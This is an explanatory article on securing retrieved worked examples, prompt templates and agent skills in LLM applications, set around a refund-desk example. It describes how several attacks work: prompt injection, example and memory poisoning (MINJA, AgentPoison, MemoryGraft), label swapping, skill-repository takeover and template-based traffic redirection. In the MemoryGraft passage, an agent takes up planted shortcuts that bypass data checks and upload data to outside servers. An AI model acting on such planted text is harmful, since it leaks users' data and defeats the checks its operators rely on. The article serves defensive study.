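# Provenance and trust controls for retrieved worked examples and reusable prompt templates in LLM applications

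## How outside examples and templates enter an application

A large language model (LLM) generates text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. In a finished product, the user types only a small part of the prompt. The application assembles the rest for each request from instructions, reference material and samples of good answers. Developers often take these parts from elsewhere. They fetch ready-made prompts from public collections, copy them from other people's code, and fill data stores with past cases supplied by business partners or the software itself. Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item, how it arrived and what has happened to it since. Trust controls are the measures developers use to check borrowed text, keep it at a known version and limit what it can do.

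### Assembling the prompt

A retailer's support desk might use an LLM to draft refund decisions. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund, the desk's software combines system instructions, a template, some worked examples and the customer's request into a prompt for the model.

The system instructions are standing rules that the retailer's own developers wrote, such as when to pass a case to a person. The prompt template supplies the wording of the task. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, describe a template as fixed text combined with placeholders that the application fills at run time. One of their samples casts the model as a music recommender, fixes the format of its reply and leaves a slot for what the listener wants. The support desk did not write its template. A developer found it in a public prompt library, a registry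 from which software fetches templates by name and version, and it looks like this:

```
Draft a decision on the customer's refund request.
Refund policy: {policy}
Earlier requests, each with the desk's decision: {examples}
Reply "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", with a two-sentence reason.
```

The software replaces `{policy}` with a passage from the company's files and `{examples}` with worked examples. A worked example pairs an input with an answer or procedure to imitate, here an old refund request and its decision. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, illustrates the technique with three short product reviews labelled positive, neutral and negative. The model follows the pattern to label the next review, without further training. The customer's message about the kettle completes the prompt. A chat template, a formatting program shipped with the model and unrelated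 to the prompt template above, then turns the separate messages into the single text the model processes.

The placement of each part matters because OpenAI's models give developer messages priority over user messages. OpenAI compares the two to a function and its arguments, with the developer message setting the rules and the user message supplying the values. In OpenAI's guide, a developer message usually contains identity, instructions, examples and context, in that order. Worked examples therefore normally have the same priority as the developer's own rules, so an example written by a partner firm would take priority over the customer's message.

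Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping examples in tags so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. This helps the model parse a long prompt, but the tags are themselves text in the prompt and keep examples separate only if the model treats them as boundaries. A plain example tag also doesn't identify who wrote its contents.

### Choosing examples by similarity

The support desk has a pool of 1,000 worked examples, far more than it wants to put into every prompt, so it retrieves the 4 that most resemble the current request. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software computes a vector **e**<sub>d</sub> for every example in advance and a vector **e**<sub>x</sub> for the request when it comes in. It then scores each example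 by cosine similarity,

cos(**e**<sub>x</sub>, **e**<sub>d</sub>) = (**e**<sub>x</sub> · **e**<sub>d</sub>) / (‖**e**<sub>x</sub>‖ ‖**e**<sub>d</sub>‖),

and keeps the top scorers. The kettle complaint will probably bring back cases about damaged kitchen goods.

Searching for worked examples similar to the user's input is a standard feature of tools for building LLM applications. LangChain, a company that sells such tools, provides a ready-made component, *SemanticSimilarityExampleSelector*, that returns 4 examples unless the developer sets another number. The company also offers this kind of search as a hosted service, which it announced in *Dynamic few-shot example selection in open beta*.

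The formula does not account for who wrote an example, when they wrote it, or whether its answer was right. Closeness is a rough guide even among examples written in good faith. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that examples similar to the input often do little to improve the model's decision. Staff wrote 950 of the desk's examples and partner firms wrote the other 50. Although partner examples make up only 5% of the pool, they can fill all four places in a given prompt if a few of them are close enough to the input.

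### Prompt injection and poisoning

Two kinds of attack recur throughout the literature. Prompt injection puts text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give. Poisoning places harmful or false items in a store so that an application retrieves them later.

At the refund desk, an injection might be an instruction in a partner's example to approve every claim against a rival seller. Poisoning could be subtler, because the partner might submit a few cases in plain, polite language that contain wrong decisions but no instructions. A filter that looks for commands would miss them. Someone can also combine the two by storing an item that contains an injection and waiting for a request to retrieve it.

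### Five routes in

**Public prompt libraries.** LangChain runs a public prompt library on its LangSmith platform. LangChain's *Manage prompts* calls the public prompts "user-generated and unverified" and states that the company does not review them. According to *langsmith.client.Client.push_prompt*, the reference entry for the publishing command, a new prompt stays private unless its author makes it public, and pushing to an existing name updates that prompt.

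Each version of a prompt has its own identifier, a commit hash, but developers can also request a version by a tag such as "production", which can be moved to another version at any time. By default, everyone in the author's workspace with tagging permission can move tags and delete the prompt. A stricter setting reserves both powers for named owners. The refund desk is in neither group, so if its code requests the "production" version, strangers can change which prompt it runs. Because some templates also include model settings, those may change too.

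OpenAI's platform let teams save their own private prompts and call them by ID. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that it was ending the feature, with shutdown scheduled for November 30. It now tells developers to keep prompts in their application code, where changes go through code review and tests. If a team copies a template from a public library into its code, only someone with access to that code can change the copy.

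Many templates never pass through a library. Mao and colleagues extracted 2,163 templates from public GitHub projects, including tools from Uber and Microsoft. Their initial collection ranged from personal demos to widely adopted applications. They removed projects that had fewer than five stars or no update in the past year, and considered the rest representative. Developers who copy templates from GitHub may not filter projects this way.

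A repository's maintainers can change its contents, as can outsiders whose contributions they accept. Once a developer pastes an example or template into an application, later changes to the repository don't affect that copy, so the application also misses corrections. If a script instead downloads the file again at every build, the maintainers can still change the text the application uses.

**Agent skills.** An AI agent is an LLM application that works through a task in steps, calling other software as it goes. An agent skill is a shareable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. It is in effect both a template and a procedure. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide harmful content in the description an agent uses to select the skill, in the instructions, or in the scripts.

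For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, and found that the marketplaces differ in who can publish and change a skill. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, stores the skills itself and requires publishers to log in through GitHub. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions but links to outside repositories. Skills.sh has no publisher login. It lists a skill once users download it with a command-line tool that reports back, and each later download comes directly from GitHub. On both SkillsDirectory and Skills.sh, therefore, whoever controls the repository can change the skill. The marketplaces' indexes were also out of date, listing 21,800 skills that were no longer in the repositories when the researchers tried to fetch them.

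A stranger can take over a repository's address without a break-in. When someone renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address, but the old username becomes free. Someone else can register it and create a repository with the old name, unless the original had enough downloads for GitHub to retire that name. The marketplace's link then leads to the new owner's files. Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this by registering abandoned usernames and typing in the repository names, but they stopped before creating any repositories. They found seven repositories open to takeover, with 121 skills pointing to them. Among the affected skills on Skills.sh, the most popular had 2,032 downloads and the median was 25. The full number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars.

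Publishing rules have tightened in places. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a marketplace that accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. ClawHub now checks that the publisher is allowed to act for the named owner and keeps every release, including updates, out of search and download until it passes automated security checks, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. Neither rule affects skills already on users' machines, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that removing a malicious skill from a marketplace leaves existing copies in place.

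**Partner and user contributions.** The refund desk's 50 partner examples are in this category. A partner that sells through the retailer may prefer that the desk refuse refunds on its goods. Partners can't change the stored text after a one-time import, but a live feed lets them rewrite an example months after someone approved it.

Ordinary users can sometimes write to a store without having an account on it, even if no one meant to let them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports on an attack called MINJA, which planted entries in an agent's memory purely by sending it queries and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. That figure measures how often the entries got in, not how often they later did damage.

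Many agents save records of their past tasks and reuse them as worked examples. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this design case-based memory. One setup in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) uses cosine similarity to retrieve the single most similar past run, then puts the raw record into the prompt.

The record of an agent's run contains whatever the agent read along the way, including web pages, replies from other software, and messages from customers. It is therefore not necessarily the safest source of examples, even though the agent wrote it. Chu describes how a hostile document that turns up in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

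A store of worked examples may be fixed once it is built or may keep accepting new ones. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) built a frozen bank of 623 past runs from three test environments for agents, admitting a run only after an automatic checker had accepted its final result. Each record keeps its environment, task identifier and settings for audit, but the system leaves these fields out of the similarity search and the prompt. An investigator could therefore trace a bad example to its origin, but neither the retrieval step nor the model can use that information. An agent that saves new runs during daily use keeps adding to its store, so each task is another chance for outside text to enter.

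### Four questions inside the word "trust"

A developer who calls a template "trusted" might mean that a known person wrote it, that it has not changed, that someone tested it, or that it can do little harm. A control that supports one of these claims may not support the others. Under ClawHub's rules, OpenClaw rejects "trusted", "verified", "audited" and "official" as topic labels that publishers attach to their own skills. Popularity is not reliable evidence of trustworthiness either, because it can be faked. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes campaigns in which automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and posted good reviews. One such skill reached the top of its category before anyone noticed.

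Publisher logins and digital signatures (cryptographic marks that only the holder of a secret key can produce) help identify who wrote a template or skill. For worked examples, the usual tool is an origin label, which the application sets when it stores an item to record the channel it came through. The refund desk could label each example "staff" or "partner". Even a correct label would not show whether the decision in the example is right, because staff make mistakes and most partners are honest.

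Developers can check whether an item has changed with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the item's bytes that changes if any byte does. Pinning uses a hash or a commit identifier to tie the application to one exact version. LangChain advises developers to pin external prompts to a specific commit instead of following the latest version. For the refund desk, pinning would prevent outsiders from changing the wording it uses, but it would also preserve any flaw already in the template when the desk pinned it.

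Developers can tell whether an example or template is good only by examining the item itself, which includes reading it, screening it for suspicious content and running it on test cases. In its reference documentation, LangChain tells developers to trust a public prompt's contents, "not merely the publishing account", and adds that even a prompt from their own organisation can be unsafe if someone has compromised the account. Passing a test shows only that the item meets the conditions tested. For example, the checker in *Beyond Retrieval* confirms that a run ended in the right state, but some of the stored runs include detours and failed attempts. Similarly, a refund example may be clear and polite but correct only under last year's policy.

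What an item may influence depends more on the application's design than on the item itself. Retrieval rules can limit how many of the four places go to partner examples. The software can put borrowed text in a lower-ranking message, refuse settings that come with a template, and require a member of staff to approve a draft before any money moves. These limits work whether or not anyone judged the example correctly when it came in, so they are the only protection left once a bad one is in the prompt.

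## What worked examples do to a model's output

### In-context learning

The refund desk's model decides cases differently when old decisions appear in its prompt. Researchers call this effect in-context learning. Ordinary machine learning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its answers fit the training data. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the examples act only as text in the prompt. The desk, or anyone else who can choose the examples, can therefore change how the model decides by swapping four examples, without any training.

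Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write a prompt with k worked examples as

P = I ⊕ T(x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ … ⊕ T(x<sub>k</sub>, y<sub>k</sub>) ⊕ Q(x),

where I is the instruction, T(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) is a worked example with input x<sub>i</sub> and answer y<sub>i</sub>, Q(x) is the new request, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The model gives each possible continuation of P a probability, and in the simplest setting the application takes the likeliest one. A changed example changes P, so it can change any of those probabilities. When k is 0, the prompt contains only the instruction and the request, which researchers call zero-shot prompting.

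Researchers have not settled why this works. Dwivedi and Soni outline two earlier lines of work. In one, Xie and colleagues treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Training gives the model prior probabilities for which task a text belongs to, and each example shifts them. On this account, four refund decisions indicate which of many ways of judging refunds the model should use, rather than teaching it what a refund is. In the other, Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels and found that performance on several classification tasks barely fell. The models seemed to learn mainly what the inputs and answers should look like, and much less about which answer belongs to which input.

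Both accounts suggest that examples help less when a model already does the task well. They are also consistent with effects that have little to do with an example's quality. Dwivedi and Soni cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples changed some models' accuracy by up to 30%.

### Retrieved, fixed and no examples

A developer can retrieve examples for each request, use the same few every time, or use none. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2024), Yu, He and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from 2023, on six text-classification datasets with eight examples in each prompt. The best of three retrievers raised average accuracy to 83.2%, from 79.9% with randomly chosen examples. More than half of that gain came from one dataset, TREC, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 87.8%. On two of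 the other five, the same retriever did slightly worse than random selection.

Retrieved examples can also give a model information about the application it works in. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026) tested ways of suggesting questions that a system can answer from its own data. With a fixed set of examples, the suggestions stayed close to the user's question, but the system often couldn't answer them. Retrieving examples of successes and failures for each request kept the suggestions relevant, and the system could answer more of them. Similarly, the refund desk's past decisions show how staff apply the policy to chipped enamel or a missing receipt, which no general-purpose model can know in advance.

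Choosing similar examples seems to matter less when the model can already do the task. *FewMMBench* (2026), which tested six families of models that handle images and text, found no consistent advantage for retrieved examples over random ones. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following written requests, gained little from either kind and sometimes lost accuracy, while models without that training gained much more.

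The effect of worked examples on newer models depends heavily on the task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could predict which of two research ideas would do better. Adding the same three examples to every prompt changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at the low reasoning setting and from 61.1% to 60.4% at the high setting. GPT-5.4 gained far more in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), where it answered questions about people whose stored records contradict one another. Three examples per question raised its accuracy from 68.9% to 75.4%, although that figure comes from a single run.

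Worked examples sharply improved the performance of GPT-4o, an older model, on one task and sharply reduced it on another. In *ComboBench* (2025), GPT-4o had to order the physical actions needed in a virtual-reality game. Its ordering score rose from 0.112 with no examples to 0.287 with five, and most of the gain came from the first example. In *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025), five examples reduced its accuracy at classifying the reasons for citations in Turkish papers from 88.4% to 78.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 88.4% on that task without examples, but adding them barely changed its accuracy.

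Adding more examples is not a safe remedy either. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples. They scored the results by F1, which penalizes both missed items and false matches and has a perfect score of 1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
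| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Two of the five models did best with no examples, and Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly all its earlier gains when given eight. The tests used one small dataset and small or older models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other applications. The scoring may also account for part of the pattern. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program missed correct answers that Llama 3.3 70B had placed inside longer sentences, and correcting the program raised that model's measured score by up to 206%. Their results mark only that model's figures as corrected, so answer format might also explain some of the changes in the other models' scores.

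Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar problem in mathematics tests. A widely used scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, but models working without examples often put their answer inside a marked box. Examples showed the models the expected layout, which raised their scores and made their reasoning seem better. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well without examples as with eight, regardless of how the examples were selected. Weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B still benefited from examples.

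Cheng and colleagues tested how much the strong models used the examples by replacing half of the tokens (words or word fragments) in them with "XXX". Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model they tried this on, did about as well as it had with the intact examples. But size alone is a poor predictor of how much a model benefits from examples. In *GRAD* (2025), where a separate model wrote the examples for each question, Qwen2.5-14B gained more than smaller models did on questions that resembled the example-writing model's training data.

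Average accuracy can also stay flat while individual answers change. In Cheng and colleagues' test on 1,319 school word problems, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Almost any change to a prompt can shift answers like this, so the figures don't prove that the model was following the examples. But an attacker usually cares about particular answers, and a flat average doesn't rule out an effect on those.

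Models trained to reason at length before answering can do worse when given examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models full solutions to similar problems, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 and retrieved from a collection of 114,000. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one example reduced accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three reduced it by as much as 35%. On a set of hard science questions, the loss with three examples was smaller, at 4% to 8%. All the models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the loss may differ for the large commercial models that many applications use.

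### The price of a small in-house set

The strictest control on outside examples is to accept none. The refund desk could drop worked examples or use the same four staff-written ones in every prompt. Either way, outsiders would have no example pool to write to.

Giving up retrieved examples would reduce output quality very little if the desk uses them mainly to show the model how to lay out its answer. One or two in-house examples can do that, and sometimes a clear instruction is enough. Dropping examples may even improve results on self-contained problems that a strong reasoning model can work out alone. The loss is greater when examples carry knowledge the model lacks, such as local practice or an unfamiliar sequence of steps. GPT-5.4's 6.5-point difference is a fair indication of how much an application might lose by using no examples for a task like that. Yu and colleagues' 3.3-point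 difference is a rougher guide to the effect of giving up retrieval, because their comparison used random examples and an old model. Four examples that staff chose carefully might do better than random ones.

The desk could also keep retrieval and remove only the partner examples. It would lose some coverage of partners' goods, but retrieval would still find close matches for most requests.

Because none of these studies covers the newest models or the desk's own task, the desk would have to measure for itself how much accuracy it would lose under the strict options. It could run the same past requests with no examples, with a fixed set and with retrieval, then compare the decisions with those its staff made. The test would need to be fairly large, because in Dwivedi and Soni's study, gains of 3.6 points for Gemini Flash Lite and 5.2 for GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant with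 200 articles. The strict options also have the advantage of shorter prompts, since every example adds its full length to every request.

### Wrong labels

The simplest harmful example is an ordinary case with the wrong answer. At the refund desk, it might be a genuine complaint about a cracked lid, stored with the decision "refuse" when under the policy it should be "approve".

Yu and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels on examples to mislead the model. They define attack success as the share of normal accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Most security studies instead count the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. By Yu and colleagues' measure, label swapping had a success rate of 88.8% with random examples and 91.2% with the retriever that had given the best normal accuracy. With that retriever, accuracy on SST-2,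 a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, fell from 95% to less than 1%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model must have been following the false labels.

This seems to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that random labels did little damage. One likely explanation is that random labels are sometimes right and don't consistently point towards one mistake, whereas an attacker's labels do. Irrelevant text did far less damage than wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues replaced half of the example pool with unrelated text, accuracy fell by only about 4% to 6% of its normal level. So a partner who wants the desk to refuse refunds would achieve little by filling the pool with unrelated text. Cases that closely resemble real claims would work much better, and they are also the hardest for a reviewer to spot.

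The experiment gives the attacker more power than a partner who supplies one example in twenty would have. It changes examples that are already in the prompt, while the partner's examples must first be retrieved. Newer models may also be more resistant to altered examples. When Yu and colleagues reused their altered prompts on other models, label swapping was less effective against instruction-tuned ones such as Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Across all the attacks, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 was about 6 points more robust on average than the 13-billion one. These models are all old now, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the exact numbers.

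### Altered wording and hidden triggers

An attacker can also change an example's wording. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced advICL, a method that alters the examples but not the user's request. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, and instead tries many small changes, checks how each one affects the output and keeps those that push the model towards a mistake. Prompts with more examples were more vulnerable, and a variant of the method produced examples that also misled the model on requests the attacker had never seen. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) studied the same threat later that year.

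Later work found limits to these attacks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, advICL removed 24.1% of normal accuracy with random examples, far less than label swapping, and examples tuned against one model did not work on another. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes a related result for very simple, single-layer models. Changing one example could make such a model give any answer the attacker chose. The same attack did not readily carry over to GPT-2, a small early language model, though more elaborate attacks still worked on it. An example with a plainly wrong decision needs no tuning, but an attacker who relies on odd wording therefore has to tune it to the application's model and may have to start again when the developer changes models.

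Retrieval helps when the attacker can change the user's request, for example through typos or misleading synonyms, but tends to hurt when the attacker can change the examples. Yu and colleagues found that retrieval lowered the success of attacks on the request by about 5 points on average compared with random examples, probably because closely related examples make up for the damaged wording. When the attacker changed the examples, the loss from advICL rose from 24.1% with random examples to between 27.7% and 31.5% with retrieved ones. Yu and colleagues think that models rely too much on examples that look so relevant. But in a second version of the label-swapping attack, the best retriever reduced the loss from 59.8% to 54.6%.

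Developers can also benefit from this reliance. Yu and colleagues added 16,206 deliberately damaged examples to the pool, with their correct labels, so that a request full of typos would retrieve similar text and the right answer. On the dataset they used for this test, the average loss from altered requests fell from 74.1% to 58.5% with the best retriever. They had to limit each prompt to one version of any example, original or damaged, because near-identical copies otherwise filled the prompt and made the results worse.

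Some harmful examples stay inactive until a particular word or phrase appears. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack of this kind on agents. The attack searches for trigger phrases that make an agent retrieve poisoned examples whenever a user's instruction contains them. At the refund desk, a partner could tie a set of approvals to an unusual product code and have an accomplice use that code in a claim. Tests with normal requests would miss the attack, because none would include the code. The attacker must also get the trigger into a request, which is easy for a customer but harder for someone who can only write to the pool.

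In MINJA, the query-only attack on agent memory, the attacker adds guiding text to a series of queries and shortens it step by step. The record the agent finally saves then resembles a normal request, so later users' requests are likely to retrieve it.

### Bad procedures stored as past successes

Agents save records of past tasks to reuse as worked examples, and these records often contain whole procedures. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that search these records once, at the start of a task, with agents that search again at every step. Each further search gives a bad record another chance to enter the prompt. A record can be bad simply because it describes a careless way of working as one that succeeded, even if it contains no trigger or false facts.

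Srivastava and He built their attack, MemoryGraft, around records like this. Their target was DataInterpreter, an agent that analyses data by writing and running code. It is part of MetaGPT, a framework for building software with several cooperating agents, and in this experiment it ran on GPT-4o. The attacker, who can't edit the agent's memory directly, leaves a documentation file where the agent will read it, for example in a code repository. The agent runs code from the file, which builds a memory store and saves it where later sessions will load it.

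Of the store's 110 records, 100 described sound practice, such as counting duplicate rows before deleting them and logging how many were removed. The other ten described dangerous shortcuts but were tagged "validated" and "safe". One answered a question about checking a file's structure with instructions for the agent to read every column as text and mark the check as passed. Another recommended uploading a model's results and the dataset to an outside server to share the results with partners.

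The agent searched this store in two ways. BM25, a keyword method, ranked the records by the words they shared with the request, and an embedding search ranked them by similarity of meaning. The agent used the top three records from each search, so a poisoned record had to rank well in only one. Srivastava and He believe this made the attack much stronger, but they did not run either search alone to check.

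The agent retrieved 48 records across 12 test requests, an average of four per request. Of the 48, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, though poisoned records made up only 9.1% of the store.

The experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. GPT-4o may have followed some of the records and ignored others, and a newer model might behave differently.

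The requests also made the attack look more effective than it might be in daily use. Several explicitly ask for a shortcut, such as "bypass data quality checks that are failing" and "upload packaged data for review without approvals", although Srivastava and He present them as common tasks. A search that works correctly would return records about bypassing checks and uploading data for these requests. Srivastava and He included no comparison group of neutral requests, so we can learn little from the 47.9% about how often a careful user would meet a poisoned record.

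The setup favoured the attacker in two further ways. The attacker's file created the entire store, including the 100 good records, so the ten bad ones did not have to compete with thousands of genuine experiences. The attack also relied on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and anyone who can exploit this behaviour could steal the data immediately, without planting a memory. Srivastava and He acknowledge that their samples were small and handmade and that their attacker knew which files the agent would read.

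Even so, the experiment shows that the refund desk's partner examples pose a real risk, because a few records written to match a particular kind of request can crowd out a much larger number of good ones. Srivastava and He suggest having the agent sign records of its own work so that it can reject planted ones, but they did not test this.

### Why "treat this as data" does not work for examples

Developers who put outside documents into a prompt often tell the model to use the information in them and ignore any instructions. This is sensible for documents because the useful part can, at least in principle, be separated from the dangerous part. For example, the refund desk's model can take the length of a warranty from a manual and ignore a line telling it to approve every claim.

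A worked example shows a model how to do a task rather than supplying facts for its answer. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of accident reports. Its system retrieves old reports with expert annotations to show the model how to annotate a new one, but all the facts about the new accident must come from the new report.

The refund desk likewise includes an old decision so that the model will decide the new case the same way. An instruction to treat the example only as data would remove most of that benefit if the model followed it, and would not protect against a bad decision if the model kept imitating the example. The instruction might still help against prompt injection, since the desk never needed the model to follow a command hidden in an example. It can't help when the harmful part is the decision itself, written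 in the same plain language as all the others.

The nearest experimental evidence for this argument about what examples are for is indirect. Wang and colleagues examined why good solutions to similar problems made reasoning models less accurate, and found that the models often copied them too literally. In one case, a correct example and the new problem both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18, to minimize the difference between two numbers. The new problem asked for numbers divisible by 22. Misled by the resemblance, the model reused the two groups of 18 and missed the divisibility rules it needed.

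Wang and colleagues then let the model reason with the example in view, but removed the example before the model answered from the question and its own reasoning. This worked better than leaving the example in place throughout, but not as well as using no example. In a more elaborate version, the model compares the two problems, writes down which techniques carry over, and solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the mathematics competition rose from 34% to 48%.

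Such methods make good examples more useful by reducing blind copying, but they were not designed to stop bad examples. If a partner's examples all refuse refunds on cracked lids, the model could extract "cracked lids don't qualify" as a general rule and apply it when the original examples are no longer visible. The mistake might be harder to trace because the rule would be in the model's own words.

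If an application needs a model to copy only the form of an answer, a developer could use examples that show the layout without passing on anyone's judgement. In tests with the uncorrected scoring program, Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and answers in their examples with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is". These stripped examples still helped the models produce answers that the program could read, though less than full examples did. The refund desk would need more than this, because it wants the model to copy the judgement as well.

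## What happens when a template is fetched and filled

Worked examples affect the refund desk only through the model, which reads them as text. A prompt template can also affect the desk's software, because the software acts on the stored file before the model receives anything. The software takes five steps, and an outsider may control part of each.

| Step | What the desk's software does | What an outsider may control |
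|---|---|---|
| Resolve the name | Asks the library which version a name or tag refers to | Which version that is |
| Download | Fetches the stored file | Everything in the file |
| Rebuild | Turns the file into working parts of the program | Which parts it creates, and with what settings |
| Fill | Puts the policy and the examples into the slots | The wording, and any expressions inside the slots |
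| Send | Passes the finished prompt to the model | The model's address, if the file sets it, or the chat template, if the outsider supplied the model file |

Pinning the template to one commit settles only the first step.

### Rebuilding the template from a file

While a program runs, it holds a template as an object, which is a bundle of data and the functions that work on it. A library can store only files, so the software writes the object out as text and later rebuilds it, a step called deserialisation. The file has to record which class (type of object) to create and which arguments to create it with. In simplified form, a stored copy of the refund template might contain this:

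```
class:    PromptTemplate
text:     Draft a decision on the customer's refund request. ...
slots:    policy, examples
model:    name, web address, request headers
secrets:  names of environment variables to read
```

The desk's developers wanted the template's text and slots. The stranger who published it also wrote the last two lines, which configure the connection to the model.

Until 2026, LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), which programs use to fetch prompts, handled a stranger's prompt the same way as a colleague's. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45134 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) dates the advisory to May 13. According to the fullest account, the open vulnerability database OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026), a stored prompt could set the model's name and web address, the headers sent with each request, and other arguments.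 LangChain had built these settings in as features, but they mean that developers should treat a prompt as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

The model's address is the most dangerous setting. If a template pointed the refund desk at a stranger's server, the desk would send that server its customers' messages, its policy and its examples. It might also send its API key, the password for using the model and billing that use to the desk's account. An address inside the retailer's network could make the desk's server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. A stored prompt could also name environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and keys. If the developer had turned on the `secrets_from_env` option, the SDK read those variables while rebuilding the prompt.

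An application was exposed only if it fetched a public prompt by its owner and name, an untrusted or compromised account had published or changed that prompt, and the application used the prompt without checking its contents. The refund desk's developers can see whether their application fetches prompts this way and whether it checks them, but they can't easily tell whether someone has broken into the publisher's account.

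OSV lists the severity as 7.1 out of 10, based on a high risk to confidential data and a low risk that an attacker alters anything. The second rating seems too low for the refund desk, because whoever receives its requests can also write the replies, including the word "approve".

LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0 of the SDK for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript. The SDK now refuses to fetch a public prompt unless the developer's code passes `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True`, or the JavaScript equivalent. The flag makes the developer acknowledge the risk, but it doesn't make the file safer. Once set, it applies to every later version the code fetches, so a developer who reviews one version and then follows a movable tag approves later versions without reviewing them.

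The new block doesn't apply to prompts from the developer's own organisation, which the code requests by name alone. The SDK treats these prompts as trusted, so someone with a leaked LangSmith key could replace the desk's in-house template with one that redirects its traffic, and the SDK would load it without a warning. LangChain leaves this risk to the organisation and advises it to review prompts as it would code. A public template copied into the in-house library also avoids the block, and it keeps its original settings.

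An earlier flaw shows that limiting which classes a file can create isn't enough. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026, severity 9.3) concerns the key "lc", which LangChain uses to mark its own objects in stored data. LangChain failed to escape that key when it appeared in ordinary data, so text from a user or a model's reply could become an object when the program reloaded it. The flaw also affected programs that loaded untrusted files from LangChain's public library. LangChain already refused classes from outside its own packages, but some classes inside them contact a network or open files as soon as they are created. It also read secrets from the environment by default. In response, LangChain narrowed the list of permitted classes, turned off the reading of secrets, and blocked templates in Jinja2, a language discussed below.

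CVE-2026-45134 got around class limits differently. A class that connects to a model is legitimate, but the harm comes from the address it receives. A safe list therefore has to cover the settings in a file as well as the classes.

### AgentSmith

LangChain had dealt with a similar problem on its website. In June 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed a flaw it called AgentSmith, with a severity of 8.8. The Hacker News describes how it worked. LangSmith let users test a prompt against any model server compatible with OpenAI's interface, so an attacker could publish an agent in the public library with their own server already filled in. When a visitor pressed "Try It", their messages, uploaded files and OpenAI key passed through that server. If the visitor cloned the agent into their company's workspace, the clone kept the attacker's server setting and the leak continued.

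Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain released a fix on November 6. LangChain now warns users when they clone an agent with a custom server and shows a banner on the agent's page.

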